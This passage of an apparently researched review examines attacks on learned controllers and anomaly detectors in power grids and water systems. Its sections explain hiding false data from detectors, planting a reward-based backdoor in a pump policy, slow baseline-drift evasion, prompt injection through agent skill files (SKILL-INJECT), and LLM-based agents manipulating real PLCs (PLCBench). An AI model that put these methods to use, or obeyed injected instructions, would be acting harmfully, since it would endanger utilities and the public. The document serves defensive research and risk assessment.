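Falsifying data is a more natural way to attack a learned controller, but most attackers who do this need the policy or a way to query it. Broda-Milian and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who had only a record of the policy's past inputs and actions. The attacker used the record to train an imitation of the policy, then used the imitation to calculate false data. To wipe out the battery controller's savings, the attacker had to shift readings by about 5 or 6 per cent of their range for policies that could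 choose any charging rate, and by 13 per cent for the policy limited to fixed rates. Errors above 3 per cent were statistically detectable in the same study, so this attack, though easier to prepare than the others, is harder to hide.

Tjhay and colleagues consider only false inputs, partly because they expect utilities to keep the policy on secure computers from which they can quickly restore it. This seems optimistic for some utilities, because intruders in recorded attacks have rewritten the programs of conventional controllers and copied their project files.

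Most of these studies use a limit on the size of the errors in place of the operator's checks. Tjhay and colleagues take their 10 per cent limit from earlier work, which found that state estimation misses smaller errors. This limit seems about right for a single reading, because the control software tested by Teixeira and colleagues rejected a false line flow only when the error exceeded about 12 per cent. But errors in many readings at once add up in the residual unless they are consistent with one another, as in the attack by Liu and colleagues. The attackers in these studies choose errors for their effect on the policy, so the errors may not be consistent. The grid studies do not describe running the false data through a state estimator, and an operator's ordinary checks might catch some of the attacks.

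Checking how sensor readings change from one to the next might catch even the stealthier attack on the building. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that these changes differed statistically from normal ones when the readings were false. However, their test used the true readings for comparison, which a real defender would not have.

The simulations also leave out human operators. In one run that Pan and colleagues describe, losing a line caused another to overload at the next step, but the grid became unstable only after half an hour, so an operator watching the screen would have had some time to intervene. Tjhay and colleagues have in mind an advisory system whose recommendations a dispatcher can reject, but in their simulation the recommendations took effect directly. These omissions probably make the attacks look more damaging than they would be in a staffed control room with working protection,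 though the exaggeration is smaller where the false data also appear on the operator's screen.

### How conventional controllers fare

Attackers can also defeat conventional controllers in simulation. Shereen, Kazari and Dán, in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*, attacked the system that adjusts generators to keep a grid's frequency steady. In each area of the grid, the controller calculates

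error = deviation in power exchanged with other areas + β × deviation in frequency

where β is a fixed number that sets the weight of the frequency. It then changes the generators' target output at a rate of −k × error, where k is another fixed number.

An engineer can predict exactly how this conventional control rule will respond to any false measurement, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, with full knowledge of the grid's model, still drove the simulated frequency past critical limits without triggering existing detectors. Detectors trained with machine learning detected the attack significantly better. Learning can therefore also help the defence, even on a grid with a conventional controller.

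Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an even simpler rule. Inverters, which connect batteries and solar panels to the grid, adjust their power in proportion to the frequency deviation. The attacker could change the proportion at one inverter at a time, and a negative value made the inverter amplify disturbances it would normally damp. This attack alters the controller itself, so its results are hard to compare with those of attacks that falsify measurements.

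The best of the three trained attackers scored 1,085, compared with 584 for the best attack that never varied. But the winning attacker partly exploited numerical errors in the simulation. Such errors could inflate the results of any trained attacker, including those used against learned controllers, so researchers need to check whether a successful attack relies on real physics.

Both studies show that a conventional controller is not necessarily secure, but neither compares it with a learned one. The voltage-control test by Chen and colleagues is still the best available evidence on whether learning makes a controller less secure. The pattern was the same on the six-node grid as on the 39-node one. Chosen errors lowered the A2C policy's result by 2.8 points and the conventional controller's by 0.1.

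A utility would also weigh such losses against any benefit in normal operation. On the six-node grid, the A2C policy scored 0.36 points better than the conventional controller with true data and 2.33 points worse under attack. If q is the fraction of the time that the grid is under attack, the two have the same average when

0.36 × (1 − q) = 2.33 × q

which gives q of about 13 per cent. Judged by its average, the learned policy would be preferable if attacks took up less than that share of the time, and the conventional controller if they took up more. On the 39-node grid, it had no advantage with true data, so any attack at all would make it the worse choice. Averages can be badly misleading here, however, because an attacker can wait for the hour when a wrong decision does the most damage, and a year of small energy savings may not make up for one blackout.

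A fair comparison of learned and rule-based controllers would design a separate attack for each controller, give both the same data checks and relays, and measure physical harm, such as demand left unserved. The L2RPN simulator makes much of this possible. The learned controller that Tjhay and colleagues attacked comes from a 2023 paper that compared learned controllers with advanced rule-based ones. Even cutting the same random lines under both kinds of controller would show how much of the KAIST controller's fall from 738 steps to 55 was due to learning.

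## Experiments on water systems and real controllers

Researchers who study attacks on water systems can experiment on working equipment, whereas the grid experiments were simulated. They have used this equipment mainly to test learned anomaly detectors and hardly ever to test learned controllers. Much of their work relies on two datasets, one recorded at a small treatment plant in Singapore and the other simulated for a contest.

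### The SWaT testbed

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, purifies about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute. Its six stages include chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, and each has its own PLC. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the testbed's designers worked closely with engineers from PUB, Singapore's national water agency.

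In 2015, researchers ran the plant for eleven days and recorded 51 sensor and actuator values every second. They ran it without attacks for seven days and staged 36 attacks during the other four. According to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017), 26 of the attacks tampered with one point in one stage, and the rest were more complex. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) lists overflowing or draining tanks, breaking pipes and stopping filtration among the aims of the attacks. In one attack, a tank's level reading stayed fixed for 20 minutes while a pump drew water out.

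The records are widely used but contain inconsistencies. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41 attacks rather than 36. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found one attack whose start and end times did not match any on the official list. It also notes that one attack lasted 598 minutes, while all the others lasted less than 30. Researchers often score a detector by its recall, the share of the time under attack that it flags. The long attack makes up more than a third of that time, so a detector that flagged all of it and missed the other 35 attacks would have a recall above 0.36.

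### The BATADAL contest

Taormina, Galelli and colleagues organised the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL), a contest that ran in 2016 and 2017, and described it in a 2018 paper of the same name. The contest used simulated data from C-Town, a network based on a real, medium-sized water system. C-Town has 388 junctions, seven storage tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs. Contestants received a year of normal hourly readings for 43 variables, then a second set with seven attacks, most of them hidden or only partly labelled. The organisers ranked the entries on seven further attacks.

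One attack in the second set targeted a conventional controller, a PLC that starts two pumps when the level in a tank falls below fixed thresholds. This PLC gets the level from another PLC, and the attacker replaced the true value with a false one of 0.5 metres, below both thresholds. The pumps ran for 60 hours, and the tank filled to 6.5 metres and overflowed. The attacker also altered the readings sent to the SCADA system to hide the rising level.

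The organisers scored each entry from 0 to 1 on how quickly it noticed the attacks and on how accurately it classified each hour, then averaged the two:

score = ½ × speed + ½ × accuracy

Accuracy is the average of the share of attacked hours that the entry flagged and the share of normal hours that it left unflagged. An alarm that never stops gets 1 for speed and 0.5 for accuracy, so it scores 0.75. The organisers accepted this bias towards raising alarms because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. Six of the seven teams beat 0.75, and the last scored 0.534.

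The winning entry, by Housh and Ohar, scored 0.970 and was the only one built on a physical model of the network. It estimated the demand at every junction, simulated the resulting flows, and compared them with the readings. But demand was unusually regular, and contestants had the same network model that had produced the data, which is a better match than any utility has for its own pipes. Three entries that relied on data scored between about 0.90 and 0.95, so the results do not show which approach is better. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) adds that BATADAL's synthetic data have little noise, which makes attacks easier to detect.

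### Hiding an attack from a learned detector

A detector that catches these attacks may still miss an attacker who knows it is there. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on BATADAL and on WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university as SWaT. Their main target was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces unusual readings poorly, so the size of its error indicates whether something is wrong. With n readings and an error of d<sub>i</sub> on the i-th, the detector calculates

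ε = (d<sub>1</sub>² + d<sub>2</sub>² + … + d<sub>n</sub>²) / n

and raises an alarm if ε, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold. The designers set the threshold so that 99.5 per cent of the training data fall below it.

The attacker has already disturbed the plant and now changes the readings on their way from the PLCs to the SCADA system. The simplest method is replay, which substitutes readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker has a copy of the detector, finds the reading with the largest error, tries other normal values for it, and repeats this until the alarm stops. A black-box attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and uses the autoencoder to make the abnormal readings look normal.

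The table gives the detector's recall. Without concealment it was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

| Data | Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WADI | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

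Replaying old readings from only some of the sensors usually makes an attack easier to detect, because they do not match the true readings from the other sensors and the detector has learned how readings normally go together. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors raised recall to 0.94, from 0.60 without concealment.

The result for four WADI sensors is the most worrying, but it depends on which four the attacker can alter. For each attack, Erba and colleagues chose the sensors that their unrestricted attacker had altered most often. A real intruder could not know these in advance without a copy of the detector. In a more realistic test, the attacker could alter every sensor connected to a single PLC. The white-box attack then cut recall to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.12 on WADI, so breaking into one device may be enough to evade detection.

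An operator who counts alarms can notice an attack even when recall is low. With readings every 15 minutes, a recall of 0.14 gives about 13 flagged readings in a day under attack, compared with about one false alarm on a normal day. However, the average could hide attacks that raised no alarms, and those would be the dangerous ones.

Erba and colleagues also tried the method live on WADI, where they tampered with the plant's actuators five times, for between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five attacks when they were not concealed and none when they were. The researchers only simulated falsifying the readings, and they assumed the attacker controlled all 62 sensors in use. The test therefore shows that a computer can calculate the false values fast enough (in about five milliseconds with the black-box method), but not that an intruder could insert them.

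Cruder methods can work too. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) held each sensor's reading at its average value. On one SWaT sensor, this cut a detector's recall from 0.63 to 0.06. On BATADAL, with all readings falsified, another detector's recall fell from 0.47 to 0.0005, because it checks rules about what should happen when something changes, and constant readings never trigger them. A person watching the screen would probably notice that the readings had stopped changing. The attacks defeated three of the four detectors tested. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the four from published descriptions, so those results may not match the originals exactly.

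Adding simple rules to a learned detector makes attacks harder. SWaT has 23 such rules, including one that requires an inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of a low level reading. Jia and colleagues found that existing attacks on neural networks had limited success when such rules were also used. Their own attack searched for combinations of false actuator values that also satisfied the rules. It evaded the rules and reduced the detectors' accuracy by more than 50 per cent on average. Their attacker knew everything about the detector but could only observe whether data passed the rules. Retraining the detectors on falsified data generally didn't help unless the falsifications were large.

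### From detectors to controllers

In all these experiments, the detector was the learned component, and conventional logic ran the pumps and valves. This matters for judging risk, because an attacker who fools a controller changes what the plant does, while a utility whose detector is fooled is no worse off than one without a detector, as long as its staff still make their own checks.

The detector results are still relevant to learned control because a learned pump scheduler would probably take its readings from the SCADA system, where the attackers in Erba and colleagues' study inserted false data. Readings that hide an overflowing tank from the detector would also hide it from the scheduler, which might keep pumping. This is an inference from where the scheduler would get its readings, and nobody appears to have tested it.

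Few, if any, attacks on learned controllers of pumps or stormwater seem to have been published. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) trains a policy to set pump speeds in simulated networks, and *The Pump Scheduling Problem* provides a simulator and three years of minute-by-minute records from a human-operated facility. Both are about efficient operation, not attacks. It is less clear whether anyone has attacked learned control of chemical dosing or aeration (blowing air through wastewater to supply oxygen to the bacteria that clean it).

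The C-Town model and the software that simulated the BATADAL attacks are both public. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) has since analysed subtler false data for water networks, including coordinated changes to several readings, against several kinds of detector. Researchers could replace C-Town's level rules with a learned policy and repeat the attack that ran two pumps for 60 hours. The level rule failed completely against one false reading, so a policy that weighed all seven tanks might do better. They could also test false data designed for that policy, which might do more damage than the original attack. Until someone runs both tests, water research has no equivalent of the voltage-control comparison by Chen and colleagues, and no direct evidence that a learned pump controller is more or less secure than the rule it replaces.

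### How water differs from electricity

Results from grid simulations are a poor substitute for experiments on water systems, which fail differently. The most obvious difference is that they fail more slowly. *PIA* (2026), which uses BATADAL to test a newer detector, reports attacks lasting 24 to 110 hours. Under attack, the best-known learned grid controller blacked out its simulated grid in about three hours. Tanks store water for hours or days, while the grid has to match supply and demand continuously with little storage, so a water utility has more time to notice an attack.

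However, some harm to a water system happens quickly. For example, Jia and colleagues describe an attack intended to burst a pipe by starting a second pump while the first is running. Small tanks also empty faster than large ones, which is presumably why the attacks on SWaT could be so short. The time an attack took at SWaT therefore doesn't indicate how long it would take in a town.

Storage protects against shortage but much less against contamination. If a dosing controller adds too much or too little chemical, the tank holds the bad water and keeps supplying it to customers after the controller has recovered. The evidence is thinnest on contamination. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) points out that BATADAL and the detectors built on it cover flows, levels and pressures but no water chemistry, and Taormina and colleagues themselves list water quality among the gaps. SWaT does dose its water, but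 it is small and has no customers, so it can't show how far a dosing error would spread.

Water networks may also have fewer measurements to check against one another. C-Town has pressure readings at 12 of its 388 junctions. The largest test grid used by Liu and colleagues has nearly four meters per node, though test grids may be better metered than real ones. A gap this large matters for the residual test. With 43 readings and hundreds of unknown demands, many different states of C-Town fit the same data, so a detector has to assume what demand normally looks like. Sensors in water networks are also easier to reach. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Securing Water Distribution Systems* (2020) describes them as wireless and located in remote, often exposed places.

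The benefit of the slower pace probably depends on staffing. Sixty hours is plenty of time to find an overflowing tank if someone visits it, but a small utility may have nobody on site for about that long, from Friday evening to Monday morning.

### From access to lasting physical effect

Most of these experiments assume an attacker who can already change what the plant does. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often access to a controller lets an attacker do this. The experiments used four commercial PLCs connected to simulated processes (hardware in the loop). Two processes controlled the water level in tanks and two involved heating. The PLCs ran conventional programs, and the attackers were AI agents based on five language models.

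Each agent had network access to the PLC, a description of the process, and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank above 85 per cent full. It did not know the PLC's protocol, its program, or which stored values affected the process. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds, within limits of 100 actions and one hour. Zhou and colleagues judged success from process records that were independent of the agent's own account.

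| Where the run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a valid reading from the PLC | 98 | 41% |
| After a reading, before changing a value that affects the process | 5 | 2% |
| After changing such a value, without holding the goal | 62 | 26% |
| Goal held for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

The largest obstacle was learning to communicate with the PLCs. The agents had almost no trouble with two of the four PLCs, but they got a valid reading from the other two in only 24 of 120 runs. In a separate test with software in place of the PLCs and one common protocol, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. An unfamiliar protocol therefore delays an attacker but shouldn't count as protection, because a better-informed agent can get past it.

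The physical process was the second obstacle. Of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value, 62 failed to keep the process in the goal state, because the control program kept correcting the disturbance or the goal required two quantities to be right at once. In 40 of those 62, the agent still pushed the process into an abnormal state for at least five seconds. Protection often acted too late to stop the agent from succeeding. In the single-tank process, for example, protection started when the tank was 90 per cent full, but the agent only needed to keep the level above 85 per cent.

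When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more detailed measurements in three of the processes, the share of runs that reached the goal after changing a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 per cent. A learned controller also needs detailed measurements, so a utility that installs one may collect in one place the data that would help an intruder most. Separating permission to read those data from permission to change settings would reduce the risk.

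The overall success rate of 31 per cent is an average over agents that performed very differently. The best model succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, or 79 per cent, and the other four in 37 of 192. A defender should plan for the best model, since an attacker can choose it. The agents were more restricted than the intruders in the 2026 attacks on waterworks. Those intruders replaced control programs, whereas Zhou and colleagues let the agents change only the values that a running program uses.

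However, thirty seconds is a short time for a town's water tank, and the simulations didn't include operators who could intervene or equipment that could break. The study also can't show whether a learned controller would resist these agents better or worse than the conventional programs did. Researchers can swap other processes and controllers into its setup, so they could run the same attacks with a learned policy supplying the setpoints.

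AI models look much more capable when they are measured only by the plans they write. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten models on water and power scenarios. The three best commercial models produced a workable plan in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, while the best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36.2 per cent. Frenos supplied the information about the targets and used simulated environments. It did not name the models, which makes its figures hard to check.

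Frenos acknowledges that the plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. At Monterrey, too, the model identified the right gateway but failed to guess its password. Frenos sells security and has an interest in alarming results, but even if its figures are exact, they measure only how well a model plans. The 98 PLCBench runs that never obtained a valid reading better show what can happen when a plan is tried on a real controller.

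## Attacks through training data, suppliers and text

The attackers in the grid and water experiments disconnected lines, changed settings or falsified measurements while a plant was running. An attacker can also tamper with the data a controller learns from, break into the controller's supplier, or write text that a language model will process. Researchers have taken remote control of commercial solar inverters through a supplier's online systems. Poisoned training data and hidden instructions are better established in other uses of AI, and their effects on pumps and power lines are mostly inferred.

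### Tampering with what a controller learns

Poisoning means changing the training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. In reinforcement learning, an attacker might edit the plant's past records, alter the simulator so that a tank appears to refill faster than it does, or change the reward. Deleting a few records at random from several years of data would hardly matter, but a well-chosen deletion might. Wu and colleagues, who survey attacks on reinforcement learning in general, therefore overstate the risk when they write that any tampering with training data can lead to significant deviations in a model's decisions.

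Suppose a waterworks forecasts demand from 1,000 comparable past hours. Demand averages 100 cubic metres an hour overall, 130 in the busiest 50 hours and 120 in the next 50. An attacker who deletes the records of the busiest 50 hours lowers the overall average only to about 98. But if the operator sets the tank's reserve to the average demand in the busiest 5 per cent of hours, much as in Kley-Holsteg's design, the reserve falls from 130 to about 120 cubic metres.

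An engineer who checks the forecast's average error would probably miss the change. Checking the error on the busiest days, using records the attacker couldn't edit, would reveal it. The attacker would also gain fairly little for the effort, because a reserve that is 8 per cent too small matters only if something else goes wrong on a busy day.

A backdoor is a more dangerous form of poisoning. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its inputs. In the pump policy by Patel and colleagues, the reward falls by about 0.12 when one tank is outside its band for one step. An attacker with access to the training program could add a bonus of 0.2 whenever the trigger is present and the pumps are off. The bonus is larger than the penalty for that step, so training would tend to produce a policy that stops the pumps when the trigger appears. If the trigger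 were present in 1 per cent of training steps, the bonus would add at most 0.002 to the average reward, which an engineer watching the training would take for noise.

Ordinary tests have little chance of finding such a trigger. Suppose it requires three of the policy's 103 inputs to fall within a chosen hundredth of their range. If the inputs varied evenly and independently, this would happen by chance in one decision in 100<sup>3</sup>, or a million. A policy that decides every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year, so the chance that a year-long test includes the trigger even once is

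1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>35,040</sup> ≈ 0.034

or about 3 per cent. Even then, one bad decision among 35,000 would look like an ordinary mistake. Testing in the simulator is no help if the attacker altered the simulator, because the error that misled the policy in training will also make its decisions look correct in the test.

The attacker still has to make the trigger appear once the policy is in service, which may mean falsifying three inputs at the right moment. A trigger made from public information, such as the electricity tariffs on one holiday, would need no further access to the plant, but a test that covered the whole tariff calendar would include it.

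Poisoning also requires early access and patience. An intruder who can already reprogram a PLC does not need this method. It makes more sense for a dishonest employee of a supplier, or for an attacker who wants many sites to fail together.

### Models that keep learning in service

An attacker has a limited time to poison a model that is trained once and then frozen. But plants change, and CISA warns that a model becomes less accurate as new data drift away from its training data. It therefore advises operators to update and validate their models regularly, as Yokogawa did with the ENEOS policy. Each update gives an attacker another chance to introduce false records, and a model that updates itself continuously is always exposed to this risk.

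Gradual changes are the hardest to catch. Imagine a detector that learns the normal flow at a pumping station and raises an alarm if a week's average flow differs from that baseline by more than 5 per cent. Each week it updates the baseline:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × this week's flow

An attacker who always reports a flow 4 per cent above the current baseline never sets off the alarm. The baseline rises by 0.4 per cent a week, and after a year it has risen by

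1.004<sup>52</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.23

or 23 per cent. A detector with a frozen baseline would have raised the alarm in the fourth week. On the other hand, the frozen detector would also raise the alarm when the town grew, which is why designers let baselines move at all.

A utility can keep both properties by letting the model learn while comparing each new version with an old one on a fixed set of trusted records. In this example, the drift would be obvious if the new baseline were compared with last year's, but not if it were compared with last week's. The water company might also notice that it was apparently pumping far more water than its customers paid for, if its billing staff and the staff running the detector talked to each other.

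A learned controller's actions also shape the data it later learns from. If false readings lead it to keep a tank's level low for months, the new training records will contain few examples of a well-filled tank. Retraining on those records may make this behavior harder to correct, even after the attack ends.

### One supplier and many sites

The supplier of a learned controller may keep access to it for years. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. It advises owners to ask where the supplier hosts its models, whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and how staff can switch the AI features off.

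A supplier might start from a pretrained model and adapt it to each town's data. This further training will not necessarily remove a backdoor. If the town's records never contain the trigger, training does not penalize the model's response to it. Attackers could also use software updates. A device can check a digital signature to confirm that an update came from the supplier, but an attacker who has broken into the supplier's development system may be able to get a malicious update signed.

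With cloud-hosted control, the supplier's computers calculate the setpoints and send them to the plant, so anyone who breaks into those computers can send setpoints too. The plant also needs a way to keep running when the connection fails. CISA recommends sending data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access back in. This works for systems that only forecast or advise. A cloud controller in a closed loop needs a return path, which gives up part of that protection.

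Sharing a model among many sites affects the timing of failures more than their average number. Suppose 100 towns run separate systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, one town is compromised each year, and the chance that all of them are compromised in the same year is practically zero. If they share one supplier with the same 1 per cent chance, the average is still one town a year, but all 100 are compromised together about once a century.

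One town's pumps don't usually depend on another's, so losing many sites at once is bad for water systems mainly because the towns would need the same repair crews and supplier's help at the same time. It is much worse for electricity, because equipment on one grid shares the same frequency, and a grid that can absorb the loss of any one site may not absorb the loss of many together.

A large supplier may be better protected than a town that connects its PLC to the internet without a password. If the supplier's chance of a compromise were one in a thousand, the average number of affected towns would fall tenfold, though the worst case would stay the same. But attackers have more reason to target a supplier that gives access to 100 towns, so its risk probably rises as it gains customers.

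Attacks through live measurements are also easier to prepare against a widely sold controller. An attacker can buy a copy and test false readings on their own computer instead of at a working plant, and readings that mislead that copy may also mislead the same model elsewhere.

### The 46 vulnerabilities in solar power systems

Solar inverters provide the best evidence that attackers can reach a large amount of energy equipment through a supplier's systems. Household inverters typically connect to the manufacturer's cloud service, which owners and manufacturers use to monitor, adjust and update them. This evidence comes from conventional inverters and security flaws unrelated to AI.

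For *SUN:DOWN* (2025), researchers at the security company Forescout examined products from six of the largest manufacturers and found 46 new vulnerabilities, all in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. They found nothing significant in products from the other three, which include the market leader, Huawei. However, they spent limited time on each manufacturer and caution against treating this as proof of better security.

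The access the researchers found differed by manufacturer. Flaws in Growatt's cloud service could let an attacker take over customers' accounts and switch their inverters on or off. In a proof of concept, the researchers gained remote control of Sungrow inverters by combining weaknesses in the cloud service with others in the module that connects an inverter to the internet. The SMA flaw let an attacker run code on the cloud platform, which does not by itself give control of inverters.

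Forescout's public summary says that this access could have given attackers full control of an entire fleet. The slides for *SUN:DOWN* are more cautious, calling fleet control "potential" and putting a question mark beside it for each of the three manufacturers. The question marks seem right, because the researchers demonstrated control by a route that many devices shared, and control of the whole fleet is a short extrapolation from that.

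Forescout cites an estimate by Dabrowski and colleagues (2017) that a sudden imbalance of 4.5 gigawatts would push the European grid's frequency from its normal 50 hertz to below 49, at which point operators must disconnect customers. Europe has about 270 gigawatts of solar capacity, so Forescout concludes that an attacker would need to control less than 2 per cent of inverters to cause that imbalance.

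That percentage assumes panels at full output. On a day when they produce 30 per cent of capacity, an attacker would need 5.6 per cent of them, and at night the attack would remove no solar power. Large solar farms, which produce much of the power, are also less often connected to a manufacturer's cloud. Still, a leading manufacturer's share could plausibly exceed the required share on a sunny afternoon.

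Reversemode (2026) later reported vulnerabilities in larger inverters, made by Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer. They affect tens of thousands of devices with a combined output of tens of gigawatts, or roughly a megawatt each, which is more than a hundred times the size of a typical rooftop system. Reaching 4.5 gigawatts would take about 4,500 inverters of that size, compared with 536,000 household inverters in an estimate cited by Forescout.

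Attackers have already used a manufacturer's cloud platform in a less serious attack. In September 2024, according to Forescout, a group called Just Evil used stolen login details to reach the monitoring dashboards of 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis, including two hospitals. The dashboards ran on Sungrow's platform. Two months later, Lithuania approved a ban on remote access to solar management systems by manufacturers from countries it regards as security threats.

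### How the suppliers responded

The three manufacturers fixed the reported flaws before Forescout published them on 27 March 2025, but Growatt needed repeated reminders. Forescout says that Sungrow and SMA published advisories and asked it to check their repairs. GCVE's *CVE-2024-50687*, a public vulnerability record, dates Sungrow's repair of one cloud flaw to 31 October 2024. Growatt received the details on 27 November 2024 and finished its repairs on 13 March 2025. Another researcher said he had told Growatt about many similar flaws in 2022 and never got an answer.

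CISA's advisory *Growatt Cloud Applications* rates the severity of the Growatt flaws at 9.3 out of 10 and says an attacker could exploit them remotely without much difficulty.

Repairs to the cloud services needed no action from customers, but owners of Sungrow's communication modules had to install new firmware, and some probably haven't. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) points out that consumer energy devices stay in use for a long time and that their owners pay little attention to security. Sungrow says it has since centrally repaired two more cloud flaws reported by Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute, one in December 2025 (Sungrow, 2025) and one in June 2026 (Sungrow, 2026).

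Central repair spares customers the work that utilities faced in the 2026 water attacks, when each had to find and secure its own PLCs. But an intruder with the manufacturer's access could also change the equipment that every customer depends on. One of the Sungrow flaws let an attacker install their own firmware on inverters. This suggests that if a supplier distributed learned controllers through a similar channel, the same kind of attack could replace the model file.

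### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in text the model will read as part of its work, such as a utility's alarm message, work order or supplier manual. An agent that can only propose commands might then recommend a harmful setting, and one that can write setpoints might apply it.

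*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow malicious instructions in "skills", files of guidance that users install to help an agent with a particular kind of task. It used 202 test cases built from 23 skills. In one, a guide to making presentations included an instruction to back up each document to a central server, which belonged to the attacker. Attacks succeeded in up to 80 per cent of cases against general-purpose agents, which are mostly used for programming and office work.

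Repeated attempts helped the attacker. Schmotz and colleagues tried obviously harmful instructions five times each, varying the skill, the position of the line and the user's task. For most models, more than half of these instructions succeeded at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, a 50 per cent chance in five attempts would need only

1 − (1 − p)<sup>5</sup> = 0.5

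which gives p of about 13 per cent. A utility should therefore not take much comfort from an agent that resists a given attack seven times out of eight, because it may read hundreds of work orders a month.

Skill files are more like manuals and work orders than emails. Many defences try to stop a model from obeying any instruction it finds in data. This could work for an alarm log, which should contain no instructions, but it cannot work for a maintenance procedure, which consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. For example, a work order to lower a tank to 1.5 metres for cleaning may be an attack if nobody has scheduled the cleaning, but its wording can be identical to that of a routine order.

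Schmotz and colleagues tested this kind of ambiguity by giving the agents a security policy that either permitted or prohibited the action. They conclude that larger models and simple filters will not solve the problem, and that agents need authorisation that takes context into account. For the tank, that could mean checking the order against a maintenance schedule that the agent cannot edit. The models in the study date from February 2026 or earlier, so the 80 per cent figure may not hold for current ones, but the work order will still be ambiguous even if the model is better.

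An attacker also needs a way to get text to the agent. Outsiders can influence some of the text in plant data, such as fault reports from contractors. One of the Growatt flaws let anyone rename devices in other people's accounts. If a utility had used an agent to summarise alarms from those devices, an attacker could have put an instruction in a device's name. Nobody has reported such an attack, and Growatt has fixed the flaw, but it shows that a weakness that looks cosmetic in ordinary software may matter more when a language model processes the text.

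The 80 per cent figure measures only whether an agent obeys. Physical harm would also require that the agent has permission to act, the equipment accepts the command, and neither protection systems nor staff intervene in time. In PLCBench, even agents trying to disturb a process held it in the harmful state in only 31 per cent of runs. A person who approves each command could also stop the attack, unless they rely on the same falsified work order.

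### Testing agents on energy systems

A rate measured on presentations and program code is a poor estimate of the rate in a control room. KIT's *GenAI Cybersecurity for Energy Systems*, the page of a German research group that works on digital substations, describes the behavior of language models in OT environments as largely unexplored. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey agents in power systems and three other engineering fields. They find that all four lack safety guarantees that hold under attack and standard tests of trustworthiness. Meanwhile, such tools are getting closer to operations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes software that uses language models to help prepare grid data so that utility operators can detect cyber threats.

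The U.S. Department of Energy has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026 and tests models for grid operation and planning. According to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run attacks on it to see how likely it is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data. They can also compare several models under the same attacks, which would help a utility choose between two forecasting models. The tests could still miss a backdoor unless one of the attacks happened to include the trigger or looked for signs of one.

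The second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July and tests language models and agents in power systems and other OT environments. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In "configuration transfer", users change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The department designed Stormbreaker to study how both defenders and attackers could use agents.

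The announcement gives no results and does not mention prompt injection, but the first method would be suitable for testing it. Researchers could give an agent the same simulated substation and work orders, with and without a hidden instruction, and count how often its commands changed. Repeating the test with the agent allowed only to read, then to propose commands, then to send them would show how much each extra permission adds to the risk. Utilities are deciding on those permissions now, and a rate measured on a simulated substation would guide them much better than one measured in presentation software.

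## What proofs and independent safeguards can guarantee

A test can reveal an attack that works, but passing the test does not rule out other attacks. Adversarial training, as Chung and Zhang used it, does not rule them out either. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. An independent safeguard can keep the plant within limits even if the controller fails completely. Both the proof and the safeguard depend on assumptions that an attacker may be able to make false.

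### Bounding a controller's output

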